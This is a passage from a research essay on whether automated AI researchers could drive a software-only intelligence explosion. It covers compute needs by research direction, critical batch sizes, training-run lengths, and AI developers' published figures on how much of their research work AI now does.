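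The example so far doesn't include the compute that automated labor uses. Tadepalli leaves the division of compute between running AI researchers, experiments and training to future research, but it matters a lot here. If each researcher-month takes 0.1 units of compute, a type-B project needs two units, so the laboratory can do 50 of them and gets 100 points instead of 200. Above about 0.31 units per month, type A is the better choice again. So for a company with a fixed stock of chips, labor has to use little compute as well as cost little money.

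### How much compute each direction needs

Researchers have proposed several directions that might resemble type B. We can compare them using a hypothetical model with 10 billion parameters, pretrained on 200 billion tokens. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six.

| Direction | Example of one test | Operations | Share of the pretraining run |
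|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding or inference methods | 1,000 problems with 10,000 tokens each | 2 × 10^17 | 1/60,000 |
| Fine-tuning | training on 100 million tokens | 6 × 10^18 | 1/2,000 |
| Data selection | training a 1-billion-parameter proxy on 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^20 | 1/100 |
| Distillation | a 100-billion-parameter model writes 1 billion tokens, and the smaller model trains on them | 2.6 × 10^20 | 1/46 |
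| Reinforcement learning | one million attempts with 10,000 tokens each | 8 × 10^20 | 1/15 |
| Pretraining | the full run | 1.2 × 10^22 | 1 |

Scaffolding needs the least compute because the model doesn't change. Its gains can be large, since small agent teams and added planning steps both improved results with the same model. One researcher Forethought interviewed thought abundant labor could find much better prompts and scaffolding, which would particularly help research and software engineering. The same researcher said a shortage of talent limits fine-tuning more than a shortage of compute does.

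Inference methods improve how a finished model runs, for example by having it think longer, try a problem several times or generate text faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests, from first principles rather than measurements, that AI help will speed up this research more than research on architectures, because checking the results takes less compute. Methods that make a model think longer also use more compute on every run, which leaves fewer chips for experiments.

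Data selection may offer the largest gains. In an article on data bottlenecks, Forethought considers it quite plausible that better data accounts for a large part of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress. Nanochat improved more from a better dataset than from the first 20 changes Karpathy's agent made. Researchers can often identify the better of two datasets by testing them on small models.

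Generating synthetic data, which AI systems write themselves, can take much more compute. One researcher Forethought interviewed thought the best use of most AI workers would be to write a replacement for the pretraining data, so that the next model could learn from the combined work of a large organization of AI systems. If a model with 100 billion parameters wrote all 200 billion tokens for the invented model, it would use 4 × 10^22 operations, more than three times the pretraining run. If it also generated ten tokens of thought or rejected drafts for each token it kept, the total would be more than 30 times the pretraining run. A developer could reuse the data for several models, but writing it would still take a lot of compute.

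In its article on data bottlenecks, Forethought expects the problem to get worse as AI systems improve. Developers can now raise the quality of training data by filtering text or paying experts to demonstrate their skills. Beyond the level of the best human work, there are no better human examples to collect, so AI systems have to use scarce compute to reason their way to them. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not to prevent it from accelerating.

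Distillation trains a small model on a larger model's output. It can transfer existing abilities with little compute, and because the new model is smaller, a company can run more automated researchers on the same chips. But somebody has to train the larger model first, and copying its output is a poor way to build a much more capable one.

Theoretical research needs almost no compute until it produces something to test. For example, mathematical analysis produced rules for transferring hyperparameters, which replaced much of the tuning on large models. Theory could also lead to a completely new approach. One of Forethought's interviewees expected an advance comparable to the transformer within three to ten years, and thought abundant labor would greatly accelerate the exploratory research needed to find it. The gains from theory are the hardest to forecast, and researchers still have to test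 any theory about large models on large models.

### Reinforcement learning has become compute-heavy

Post-training used to take little compute compared with pretraining. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from early 2025, took 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, which was 3.75% of its pretraining compute, according to Khatri and colleagues. They also report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok-3 and Grok-4.

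If a developer started at R1-Zero's ratio and did ten times as much reinforcement learning without pretraining a larger model, the reinforcement learning would use 37.5% as much compute as pretraining. A second tenfold increase would bring it to 3.75 times as much. Research on these methods now takes a lot of compute too. The study by Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, four times as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and on a newer type of chip.

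Smaller developers can still use much less compute. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 763 GPU-hours for the final reinforcement-learning run, compared with about 17,200 for fine-tuning on examples and 25,100 for the main phase of continued pretraining. The reinforcement-learning run took about 1.4% of the recorded total, which excludes tests and discarded runs.

Reinforcement learning at the frontier is therefore no longer a direction that needs little compute. Parts of it need a lot of labor, such as building the problems a model practices on and the programs that grade its answers. Automated researchers could supply these in large numbers, but training on them would still take compute.

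### Directions that run out or stay narrow

In the invented laboratory, every type-B project yields 2 points. Suppose instead that the yield halves after every 25 projects. The first 25 yield 50 points and the next 25 yield 25. After that, a type-B project yields only 0.5 points, no more per unit of compute than type A, so the remaining 50 units of compute yield 25 points. The total is 100 points, so switching doubles the laboratory's output instead of quadrupling it. The following year, the laboratory is back to 50 points because the easy projects are gone.

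The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model faster, used a lot of labor and little compute. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements made training 33 times as fast. METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimated that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that didn't work. At that rate, a 33-fold speed-up would take about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work by one person. METR stresses that its estimate is very uncertain. Still, the contest suggests that research that needs little compute can keep producing gains for a long time, at least for one small model. At the time, AI agents had contributed only a little.

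A direction can also stop mattering before researchers run out of ideas for it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers a case in which training a model requires two processes and AI systems help to improve only one. The other process then limits the total gain, as in Amdahl's law, and the result is a "growth spurt" that ends unless AI systems start improving that process too.

Some research directions that need little compute may improve only narrow abilities. For example, a model fine-tuned to write kernels may get no better at law or medicine. This limits the effect on the wider economy, but it need not stop a software-only intelligence explosion, which only requires AI systems to get better at AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats rapid progress on tasks that are easy to check, with much slower progress elsewhere, as a real possibility. In a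 note about that study, METR (2026) lists narrow abilities and bottlenecks among the reasons an acceleration might not last, but doesn't find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming.

AI systems also have less training data about new techniques than about familiar ones. Forethought points out that language models understand the transformer so well partly because people have written millions of explanations of it and programs that use it. A technique invented by an AI system would have none of these, so a company would have to use compute to generate examples, use the technique less skillfully, or stay with familiar methods. Forethought calls this disadvantage a "paradigm tax". It would probably be highest for theory and new architectures and lowest for prompts and data filters.

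### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that in AI research, general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human insight. Chess programmers spent years encoding what strong players know, but the program that defeated the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Human knowledge helped at first, but the gains leveled off while methods that used more computation kept improving.

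Many research directions that need little compute may be temporary fixes. Prompting a model to reason step by step, for example, greatly improved its answers to mathematical problems, but developers later used reinforcement learning to train models to do this without being prompted. If a company put all its labor into scaffolding, the next large model might make most of that work unnecessary.

Sutton's explanation depends on computation continuing to get cheaper. Researchers who built their own knowledge into their systems were acting as if the available compute would stay fixed, and their methods lost because compute grew. In a software-only intelligence explosion, compute does stay fixed while labor grows, so the history of chess and Go is weaker evidence about which methods would win.

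Research that uses little compute can produce the kind of general method that Sutton favors, one that improves with more compute. The original transformer experiments needed little compute, yet transformers have benefited from scale more than almost any other method. The bitter lesson is a stronger objection to hand-built scaffolding and special-purpose fixes than to theory or small experiments on new architectures.

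Fixed compute would still remove some of the gains seen in past research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that pretraining algorithms improved by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the frontier. Over five years, these rates give total gains of about 8-fold and 98-fold. Forethought suggests that algorithmic progress might be only half as fast if training compute stopped growing, which roughly matches the difference between the two rates. A company with a fixed supply of chips could therefore progress much faster by switching to directions that need less compute than by continuing its old research, but still more slowly than extrapolating past trends would suggest.

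### What developers have chosen so far

In the decade that Whitfill and Wu studied, compute was getting cheaper relative to research labor, whereas automated researchers would make labor cheaper relative to compute. Developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning, as the economic theory would predict when compute gets cheaper. This is weak evidence for the theory, though, because developers would also have expanded reinforcement learning simply because it worked.

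If labor becomes the cheap input, the theory predicts that research will move back toward directions that need less compute per idea. Public data are too limited to show whether this has begun. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that the composition of experimental compute is unclear, and it lists no data on how much compute companies use to run AI systems for research.

Experiments with automated researchers reveal little about which directions they would choose, because Karpathy, Anthropic and P-Zero Research all gave their agents a problem and let them choose only the methods. To test whether changing direction avoids the bottleneck, researchers could give agents a broad goal, such as building the best model for a given budget, and vary the amounts of labor and compute. If agents with more labor and the same compute moved toward data, scaffolding or theory and made faster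 progress, that would be direct evidence that it does.

Companies could also use abundant labor to buy more chips. One researcher in Forethought's interviews expected AI companies to put some of their agents to work on other valuable tasks and spend the income on compute. This would relieve the bottleneck without changing the direction of research, but only as fast as they could buy and install hardware.

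## Why large training runs may remain a bottleneck

An improvement found with little compute may still need a large training run before anyone can use it. Better prompts and faster kernels work with existing models, but a new architecture or a better pretraining dataset is useful only after a developer has trained a model with it. Even perfect planning may not remove the wait for a long run, because each training update depends on the last and some problems appear only in large models. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue that digital researchers working at superhuman speed would still have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results, though they expect this to matter less for purely digital experiments than for physical ones.

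### Why extra chips eventually stop helping

In each training step, the program uses one batch of text to estimate the best change to the weights, and the next step can't begin until it has made that change. A developer with more chips can process a larger batch in the same time. This gives a more accurate estimate, so the model needs fewer steps. Once the estimate is accurate, though, more text hardly improves it.

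Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, measured this effect in language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They fitted the number of steps a model needs to reach a given loss with a simple formula:

steps = a + b/B

B is the batch size, a is the number of steps needed even with an unlimited batch, and b is roughly the amount of text needed with very small batches. The critical batch size is the largest batch that needs at most 20% more text than an efficient small batch. If the small batch has size B0, this works out as:

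critical batch size = b/(5a) + 1.2 × B0

Suppose a is 100,000 steps, b is 10 trillion tokens, and the 50-day run in the hypothetical research cycle uses batches of 10 million tokens. The critical batch size is then 32 million tokens. The table assumes that the number of chips grows with the batch size, so every step takes the same time.

| Batch, in millions of tokens | Chips | Steps | Days | Total text, in trillions of tokens |
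|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1× | 1,100,000 | 50 | 11 |
| 20 | 2× | 600,000 | 27 | 12 |
| 32 | 3.2× | 412,500 | 19 | 13.2 |
| 100 | 10× | 200,000 | 9 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 100× | 110,000 | 5 | 110 |

With 100 times the chips, the training run is ten times as fast and uses ten times as much computation. No number of chips could shorten the run to less than four and a half days.

A company with a fixed stock of chips can speed up a run this way only by taking chips from its experiments. If a single three-month run used a tenth of a year's research compute, close to Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI's final runs, it would occupy 40% of the chips. Giving the run every chip would shorten it to five weeks at best, and all experiments would stop until it finished.

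Larger runs can use larger batches, mainly because they train on more data. When Zhang and colleagues kept the amount of data fixed, their fitted curve implied that making a model eight times as large raised the critical batch size by only about 20%. When data grew along with the model, it rose 2.7-fold. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula based on these measurements, where D is the number of training tokens:

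critical batch size = 22.91 × D^0.47

For 300 billion tokens, this gives a batch of 5.7 million tokens and about 63,000 steps. For 30 trillion tokens, the amount in Microsoft AI's full-scale run, it gives a batch of 49 million tokens and about 730,000 steps. At three seconds per step, the first run would take two days and the second 25. The formula is much less certain for the second run, because that run is far larger than any the formula is based on.

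Developers can also change the batch size during a run. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that the critical batch size is close to zero at the start of training, rises quickly and then levels off. When OLMo 1B, an open language model, was trained with small batches that were later enlarged, it reached a slightly lower loss than in its original run, with 43% fewer steps. Meta also enlarged the batches while training its largest Llama 3 model, according to *Adaptive Batch Size Schedules for Distributed Training of Language Models* (2024).

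The number of chips probably limits today's largest runs more than the chain of updates does. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that delays within and between steps would cap runs at 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 operations, at least 15 times its estimate of the size likely to be possible by 2030. In a software-only intelligence explosion, the number of chips is fixed, so shorter runs would have to come from better methods.

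### How long training takes

In a sample of 38 models, Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) puts a typical frontier run at about three months.

Developers can partly choose how long a run lasts. A developer with a deadline can start early and train for longer, or wait for better methods and chips and train for less time. If efficiency grows at a continuous annual rate g, training is most effective when the run lasts 1/g years. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold, so g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4 and the best length is 8.6 months. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* points out that developers who want a model sooner would choose a shorter run, so 8.6 months is an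 upper bound.

Faster research shortens the longest training run worth doing. If chips stopped improving and automated researchers made algorithms improve ten times as fast, the limit would be about 33 days. A longer run would produce a worse model than the company could have trained by starting later. So part of the bottleneck would shrink by itself.

Reinforcement learning may be harder to shorten. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year, the later stages of training, which often use artificial reinforcement-learning tasks, have started to use as much compute as general pretraining, or more. DeepSeek's R1-Zero took about eight days of reinforcement learning on 512 chips, but it was trained on problems that a model could answer in a single response. Companies publish little about how long reinforcement learning takes on tasks that take an agent hours.

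A large training run could take months if the model learns from its own long attempts at tasks. A model that writes 100 tokens per second needs 2.8 hours for an attempt of a million tokens. If training takes 500 updates and each must wait for new attempts, the run lasts 58 days. If every attempt also includes a ten-hour experiment, the run lasts more than 200 days. Extra chips allow more attempts at once, but they don't make any single attempt much faster. Developers can start new attempts before the old ones finish, but the model then learns from attempts by an outdated version of itself, which works less well the more outdated they are. These delays matter particularly for automated researchers, because research consists of long tasks that include experiments.

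### Problems that appear only in large models

When Google trained PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, in 2022, the loss spiked on about 20 occasions. Smaller versions of the model had shown no such spikes. Each time, the team had to go back to an earlier checkpoint and skip some of the data. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) argues that scaling works only if the architecture stays numerically stable and the optimizer keeps lowering the loss as models grow, and that many optimizers don't meet this condition.

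Researchers can reproduce some of these failures with little compute. In *Small-scale Proxies for Large-scale Transformer Training Instabilities* (2023), Wortsman and colleagues triggered two known instabilities in small models by raising the learning rate. In one, the scores that attention uses to compare tokens grow until training breaks down. Fixes developed for large models also worked on the small ones. The team then measured how the attention scores grew with model size, predicted that a 4.8-billion-parameter model would become unstable at a certain learning rate, and confirmed the prediction by training one.

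Automated researchers could extend this approach to every documented instability and look for early signs of others in existing training logs. But a small model can reproduce a failure only if researchers know which conditions to imitate, and someone had to see the first examples in large runs. Faults that depend on thousands of chips working together may not appear in a small test.

A similar problem is that some methods do little until a model is capable enough, perhaps including the reinforcement learning that Anthropic's agents tried on small models. A developer can test such a method on an existing large model, but if the method needs a more capable model than any that exists, the developer can't test it until someone trains that model.

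### The dispute over near-frontier experiments

Davidson argues that more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. Skeptics reply that the experiments that matter are "near-frontier" ones, close in size to the largest training runs. They argue that when software improves, developers train more capable models instead of smaller ones, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Whitfill and Wu's frontier estimate, in which labor can hardly replace compute, relies on the same idea.

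In his note for Forethought, Davidson gives two reasons to doubt that near-frontier experiments are a bottleneck. First, researchers may not need them, because they may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. Second, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen. If these experiments were the bottleneck, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

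Growth rates determine how much the number of frontier-size training runs that the world's new chips could support has fallen. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), compute for frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At those rates, the number would halve every year. But chip sales grew about sixfold in 2023, faster than the largest runs. Genewein and colleagues give longer-term annual rates of about fourfold for the largest runs and 3.75-fold for the computing power that growing budgets and better chips provide together. At these rates, the number would take about a decade to halve.

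The worldwide number of near-frontier experiments may also be the wrong measure. Davidson's example of a near-frontier experiment is one that uses 1% of a company's compute. By that definition, a company has enough compute for 100 of them, however large its runs become. In 2012, thousands of research groups had enough hardware to train a model like AlexNet, while today only a few companies can train frontier models. The worldwide number could therefore have fallen sharply even if each leading company can run as many near-frontier experiments as before. There are no public data on how the number has changed inside those companies.

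Growth in total compute could also have hidden a shortage. Suppose the world starts with enough compute for 100 frontier-size runs, and for five years total compute grows 2.5-fold a year while the largest run grows fivefold a year. At the end, total compute is about 98 times larger but covers only about three runs of the new frontier size.

| | Start | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Runs at the current frontier size | 100 | 3 |
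| Runs at the original frontier size | 100 | about 9,800 |

Researchers in this example lose almost all of their frontier-size tests but gain 98 times as many tests at the original size. Steady progress would show that the smaller tests, or the growing number of researchers, had made up for the loss, which counts against the claim that only near-frontier tests matter. But with a fixed stock of chips, the second row would also stop growing, except through more efficient software, so the history can't show what would happen in a software-only explosion. Measured progress is also a poor guide to the number of new discoveries, because some old improvements become more valuable with scale.

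Forethought allows for this in a later study, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The study estimates how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research labor doubles. As in Tadepalli's study, this number must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. Forethought estimates about 4 before considering compute, then lowers this to 3 because experimental compute would stop growing. The reduction is modest partly because Forethought considers near-frontier experiments the most important kind, and growth in compute hasn't increased their number.

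It then lowers the estimate to 1.7, because each new scale of hardware may have given researchers a fresh set of easy discoveries. The size of this reduction is based on image recognition, where efficiency doubled every 16 months when measured at a fixed level of ability but every 9 months by another method. A further reduction to 1.2 allows for diminishing returns as software improves. The adjustments are rough, but two of them concern growing compute and together remove more than half of the original estimate. Davidson's historical argument weakens the strictest version of the skeptics' claim, but it gives much less reason to expect past progress to continue on fixed hardware.

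### Ways to avoid starting again

A developer can sometimes make a new model by training an existing one further. DeepSeek made V3.1 in 2025 by training its V3 base model on another 840 billion tokens, equal to about 6% of the original 14.8 trillion. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), Ibrahim and colleagues added a large new dataset by raising the learning rate again, gradually lowering it, and mixing in some of the old data. A 10-billion-parameter model trained first on one dataset and then on another did about as well as one trained on both from the beginning. Adding the second dataset took about half as much computation as retraining on both.

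Continued training works best for improvements in data and post-training. A very different architecture can't simply reuse the old weights, so improvements like the change from LSTMs to transformers would still need a new training run. Continued training also adds proportionally less to a model that has already trained for a long time. In Forethought's simulation of a company that keeps training one model, 60 more days of training raise the model's effective training compute only 1.6-fold, because it has already trained for 100 days.

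Another method grows a small model into a large one. In *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024), Du and colleagues trained a small model briefly, stacked copies of its layers to make a deeper one, and continued training. A 7-billion-parameter model grown this way needed 194 billion tokens to reach the loss that ordinary training reached with 300 billion. The same reduction would shorten the hypothetical 50-day run to about 32 days. Nobody knows whether the reduction would be as large for a frontier model, which trains on far more text and so depends less on where it started.

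Distillation can save more, but only for models smaller than one that already exists. In NVIDIA's *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), researchers removed parts of a 15-billion-parameter model and trained the remainder to imitate the original. The resulting 8- and 4-billion-parameter models needed up to 40 times fewer training tokens than models trained from scratch. Training the whole family, including the 15-billion-parameter model, took only 1.8 times less compute than training all three from scratch.

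Developers can also stop a run early. They usually lower the learning rate toward the planned end of a run, which makes an unfinished model worse than it needs to be. Zhang and colleagues instead kept the learning rate constant and used a running average of the weights, which performed as well as schedules with a planned end. With this method, a developer could take a usable model from the run at any time.

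Stopping a training run early often raises the loss only slightly. For a model with 10 billion parameters, the Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 2.13 after 200 billion tokens and 2.19 after 100 billion. If better methods are arriving quickly, a company might accept the higher loss, stop halfway and use the remaining time to train with an improved recipe, though it would still have to wait for that run to finish.

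### Faster learning and faster delivery

In the hypothetical 100-day research cycle, coding and testing take 50 days and the full-scale run takes the other 50. If automated researchers made every step except the full-scale run ten times faster, the cycle would still take 55 days.

| What the company is waiting for | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tested improvement | 50 days | 5 days | 10 |
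| A released model with that improvement | 100 days | 55 days | 1.8 |

The company learns ten times as fast but delivers each improvement less than twice as fast. If research continues during the run, automated researchers can complete ten rounds of improvements before it ends, and the next model can include all of them. Back-to-back runs would then produce a new model every 50 days. An improvement would wait an average of 25 days for the next run to begin and another 50 for it to finish.

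The company would not have tested any of the ten rounds at full size before starting the next run. If each round had an independent 10% chance of causing a problem in the large model, the chance that none of them did would be only about 35%. The company would then have to find the faulty change, perhaps with more medium-size tests or another large run. So learning quickly during a run is most useful when small tests are reliable.

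The speed of learning matters more for predicting how good a company's models will be in a few years, because later runs can deliver everything learned in the meantime. The speed of delivery matters more for an intelligence explosion, which requires improved models to be in use as researchers. A better training recipe doesn't make the current automated researchers smarter, but a company can use improvements to scaffolding and inference code immediately.

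With 50-day runs, a company could train at most seven generations of models in a year. Davidson's definition of an explosion requires effective training compute to grow 100,000-fold in that time, or about 5.2-fold per generation. At recent rates, software progress takes 14 to 18 months to produce a 5.2-fold gain. Such an explosion is still possible with long runs, but only if every generation brings very large improvements.

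A company could also use some of its efficiency gains to shorten its training runs. If a method halves the compute needed for a given level of ability, the company can train an equally capable model in half the time. Forethought's median estimate is that software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Halving the length of the run uses one more doubling, for a total of six, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

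This estimate assumes that runs get shorter as research speeds up. Forethought's simulation instead begins with software efficiency already doubling about every month while runs still take 100 days. In its main example, the explosion then takes 16 months instead of 5, or 10 months if runs initially take 30 days. The simulation may underestimate these delays, because the simulated company keeps training an existing model and never has to start from scratch.

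The critical batch size could also make runs harder to shorten. If a run already uses the largest efficient batch, a method that halves the data also lowers the critical batch size. By the fitted formula, the number of sequential steps falls by only 31%, rather than 50%. Smaller models or faster steps could make up the difference. How much retraining delays an explosion therefore depends on whether developers shorten their runs before they automate research. So far, frontier runs have been getting about 40% longer every year.

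## What AI developers' own measurements show so far

AI systems already do much of the research work at Anthropic and OpenAI, so the companies' records should show whether progress has sped up. Both have published detailed figures on how much work AI does, but much less on the overall pace of progress. The companies chose, defined and collected these figures themselves.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) covers code and productivity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how its researchers use AI agents. Chan, Winter and colleagues report a newer Anthropic figure for work that AI does with little supervision.

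| Company | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | over 80% | share of code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026 that Claude wrote |
| Anthropic | 8 times | code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 compared with 2024 |
| Anthropic | about 4 times | research staff's own estimate of their output with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with no AI |
| Anthropic | 26% | share of research and development work in August 2026 that AI completed with only high-level human supervision |
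| OpenAI | 3.1 | eight-hour workdays of agent running time per human workday, mid-August 2026 |
| OpenAI | over half | share of successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours in which a person had to intervene |

The first and fourth figures differ so much because Claude can write all the code for a project that a person still directs. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic describes the 26% as work that Claude "leads" and says it used its own models for the ratings. The figure was about 1% in March.

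More code doesn't necessarily mean faster research. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. The fourfold estimate is the median answer from a survey of 130 employees in March 2026, and Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, cites earlier research showing that it is hard to get calibrated answers to similar surveys.

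OpenAI's figure of 3.1 workdays measures how long agents run, which may differ a lot from how much they achieve. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. The number of experiments per person running them was higher in August 2026 than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI notes that its available compute also grew significantly. Without the number of experiments per chip, outsiders can't tell how much of the increase came from AI.

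### The overall pace

OpenAI believes agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, but expects the overall pace to rise by less than its figures for individual activities. It gives no number for the overall pace. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) finds no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. This doesn't rule out a smaller acceleration, such as 30 or 50%.

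AI can speed up some research tasks a lot while speeding up research overall only a little. In the hypothetical 100-day research cycle, making ten days of thinking and coding four times as fast saves 7.5 days, so the whole cycle is only 8% faster. But companies should look for an acceleration before research is fully automated. METR criticized the argument in Anthropic's risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before then.

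### When acceleration sustains itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, connects gains in research productivity to the overall pace. It defines self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps getting faster without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labor or training compute. This happens if better AI increases research effort, and the extra effort improves AI, by enough to make the next round of progress faster. The condition is:

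λ/(1 − φ) × u × c > 1

The first term is the return to research, where λ is the effect of research effort and φ is the effect of past progress, as in Whitfill and Wu's model. The condition assumes that φ is below 1. When progress is steady, the return to research equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so researchers can calculate it without estimating λ and φ separately.

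The other two terms use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The term u is the proportional increase in research effort from AI systems that score one point higher, and c is the number of points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. (The factor is 2.7 because the model uses natural logarithms.)

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 by assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. They base the figure for research effort on staff and chips, which have each grown about threefold a year. They leave out the growth in compute for running AI researchers, since nobody outside the companies knows its share of spending. They set c at 6.5, based on how scores rise with training compute, and assume that better algorithms raise scores in the same way. The condition is then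 u > 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point.

Making algorithms 10% more efficient adds about 0.6 points. At the threshold, this increases research effort by 10%, just enough to produce the next 10% improvement in the same time. The next improvement comes sooner above the threshold, while progress slows below it unless the company adds people or chips.

### The 9% estimate

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* roughly estimates the actual value of u from Anthropic's survey. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown any productivity gain from AI. If productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, it grew by an average factor of 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or 9%, per point. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to increase more than ninefold over the same period.

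The 9% average is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and it applies only to people's output, while research effort also includes compute for experiments. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labor also has a one-third share of research effort in a Cobb-Douglas function, quadrupling its productivity raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or 3% per point. The calculation also mixes models, because the survey asked about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are counted up to Opus 4.8.

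However, the average gain per point could be lower than the recent gain. If the first eight points had raised productivity by 30% and the next eight had brought the total gain to fourfold, the recent rate would be about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithms improve. The study assumes threefold growth, and replacing that figure with the other estimates it lists gives very different thresholds. This table changes only that assumption.

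| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small scale | 1.5× | 0.37 | 42% |
| Pretraining, frontier scale | 2.5× | 0.83 | 18% |
| Pretraining, value used in the study | 3× | 1.00 | 15% |
| All of model development, lower estimate | 3.5× | 1.14 | 13% |
| All of model development, higher estimate | 10× | 2.10 | 7% |

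With the highest estimate, 9% would already exceed the threshold. The lowest estimate may be more relevant to a software-only intelligence explosion, in which training runs couldn't keep growing. Comparing 9% with 15% therefore gives only weak evidence that self-sustaining acceleration hasn't begun, and is more useful for showing which quantities companies need to measure.

### If compute is the limit

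Some of the gap between task figures and the overall pace of research exists because some of those figures overstate productivity. The rest could have several causes, including a shortage of compute. If that shortage is the cause, adding chips would help far more than adding agents.

OpenAI's restrictions on its Astra model in August 2026 provide some evidence. On August 7, after early signs that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the company required researchers to run it in more secure environments. Over the next week, the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell 59%, but the number assigned to other models rose 17%. OpenAI calculates that the increase made up for about 85% of the drop, which implies that the total number fell by about 2%.

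Researchers evidently had other uses ready for the chips, as they would if compute were scarce. But a company would try to keep expensive chips busy even if compute weren't scarce, and OpenAI doesn't report how useful the replacement experiments were.

### If human steps are the limit

People may instead be slowing the process by reviewing code, correcting agents and choosing research directions. If so, progress would speed up when companies automated those steps or hired more people to do them, even with the same chips.

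Human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude generates more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic has responded with an automated reviewer. In a test on past code changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website for Claude. Automation could therefore relieve part of this bottleneck.

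High-level planning accounts for a tiny share of the text that agents at OpenAI generate. This is weaker evidence, because an important decision may take only a few words.

Deciding what to do next may not remain a human task for long. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, and asked Claude to propose a next step after seeing only the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the proposal with the researcher's choice. It preferred the AI's proposal 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026. The test is biased against people because Anthropic deliberately selected moments when they had made mistakes, but the improvement between models is still informative.

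Adding more agents may also fail to replace people on hard problems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites METR's experiments on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which agents found cheap improvements at first but made little progress after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Returns to spending on human labor fell much more slowly.

### If research hasn't been reorganized yet

Companies may still be using AI within research methods they designed for people. If Jones's hypothesis about adapting to new mixes of inputs is right, the gains would come later, as companies changed those methods.

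At OpenAI, agents' total running time passed total human working time only in June 2026. In July, the company reported that the share of research compute used to run internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. There are some early signs of new ways of working. One OpenAI team stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because attendance had fallen as agents took over troubleshooting. At Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026, work that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

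Companies have also had little reason to look for algorithms that work best in small training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that past improvements may have favored large runs because companies kept scaling up compute. If compute were fixed, research might find different algorithms.

But this explanation is hard to disprove without a deadline, because someone can always say that the reorganization needs more time. Davidson's suggestion that automated researchers could reorganize in days or weeks would provide one, but it applies to far more capable systems than today's.

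### Data that could tell the explanations apart

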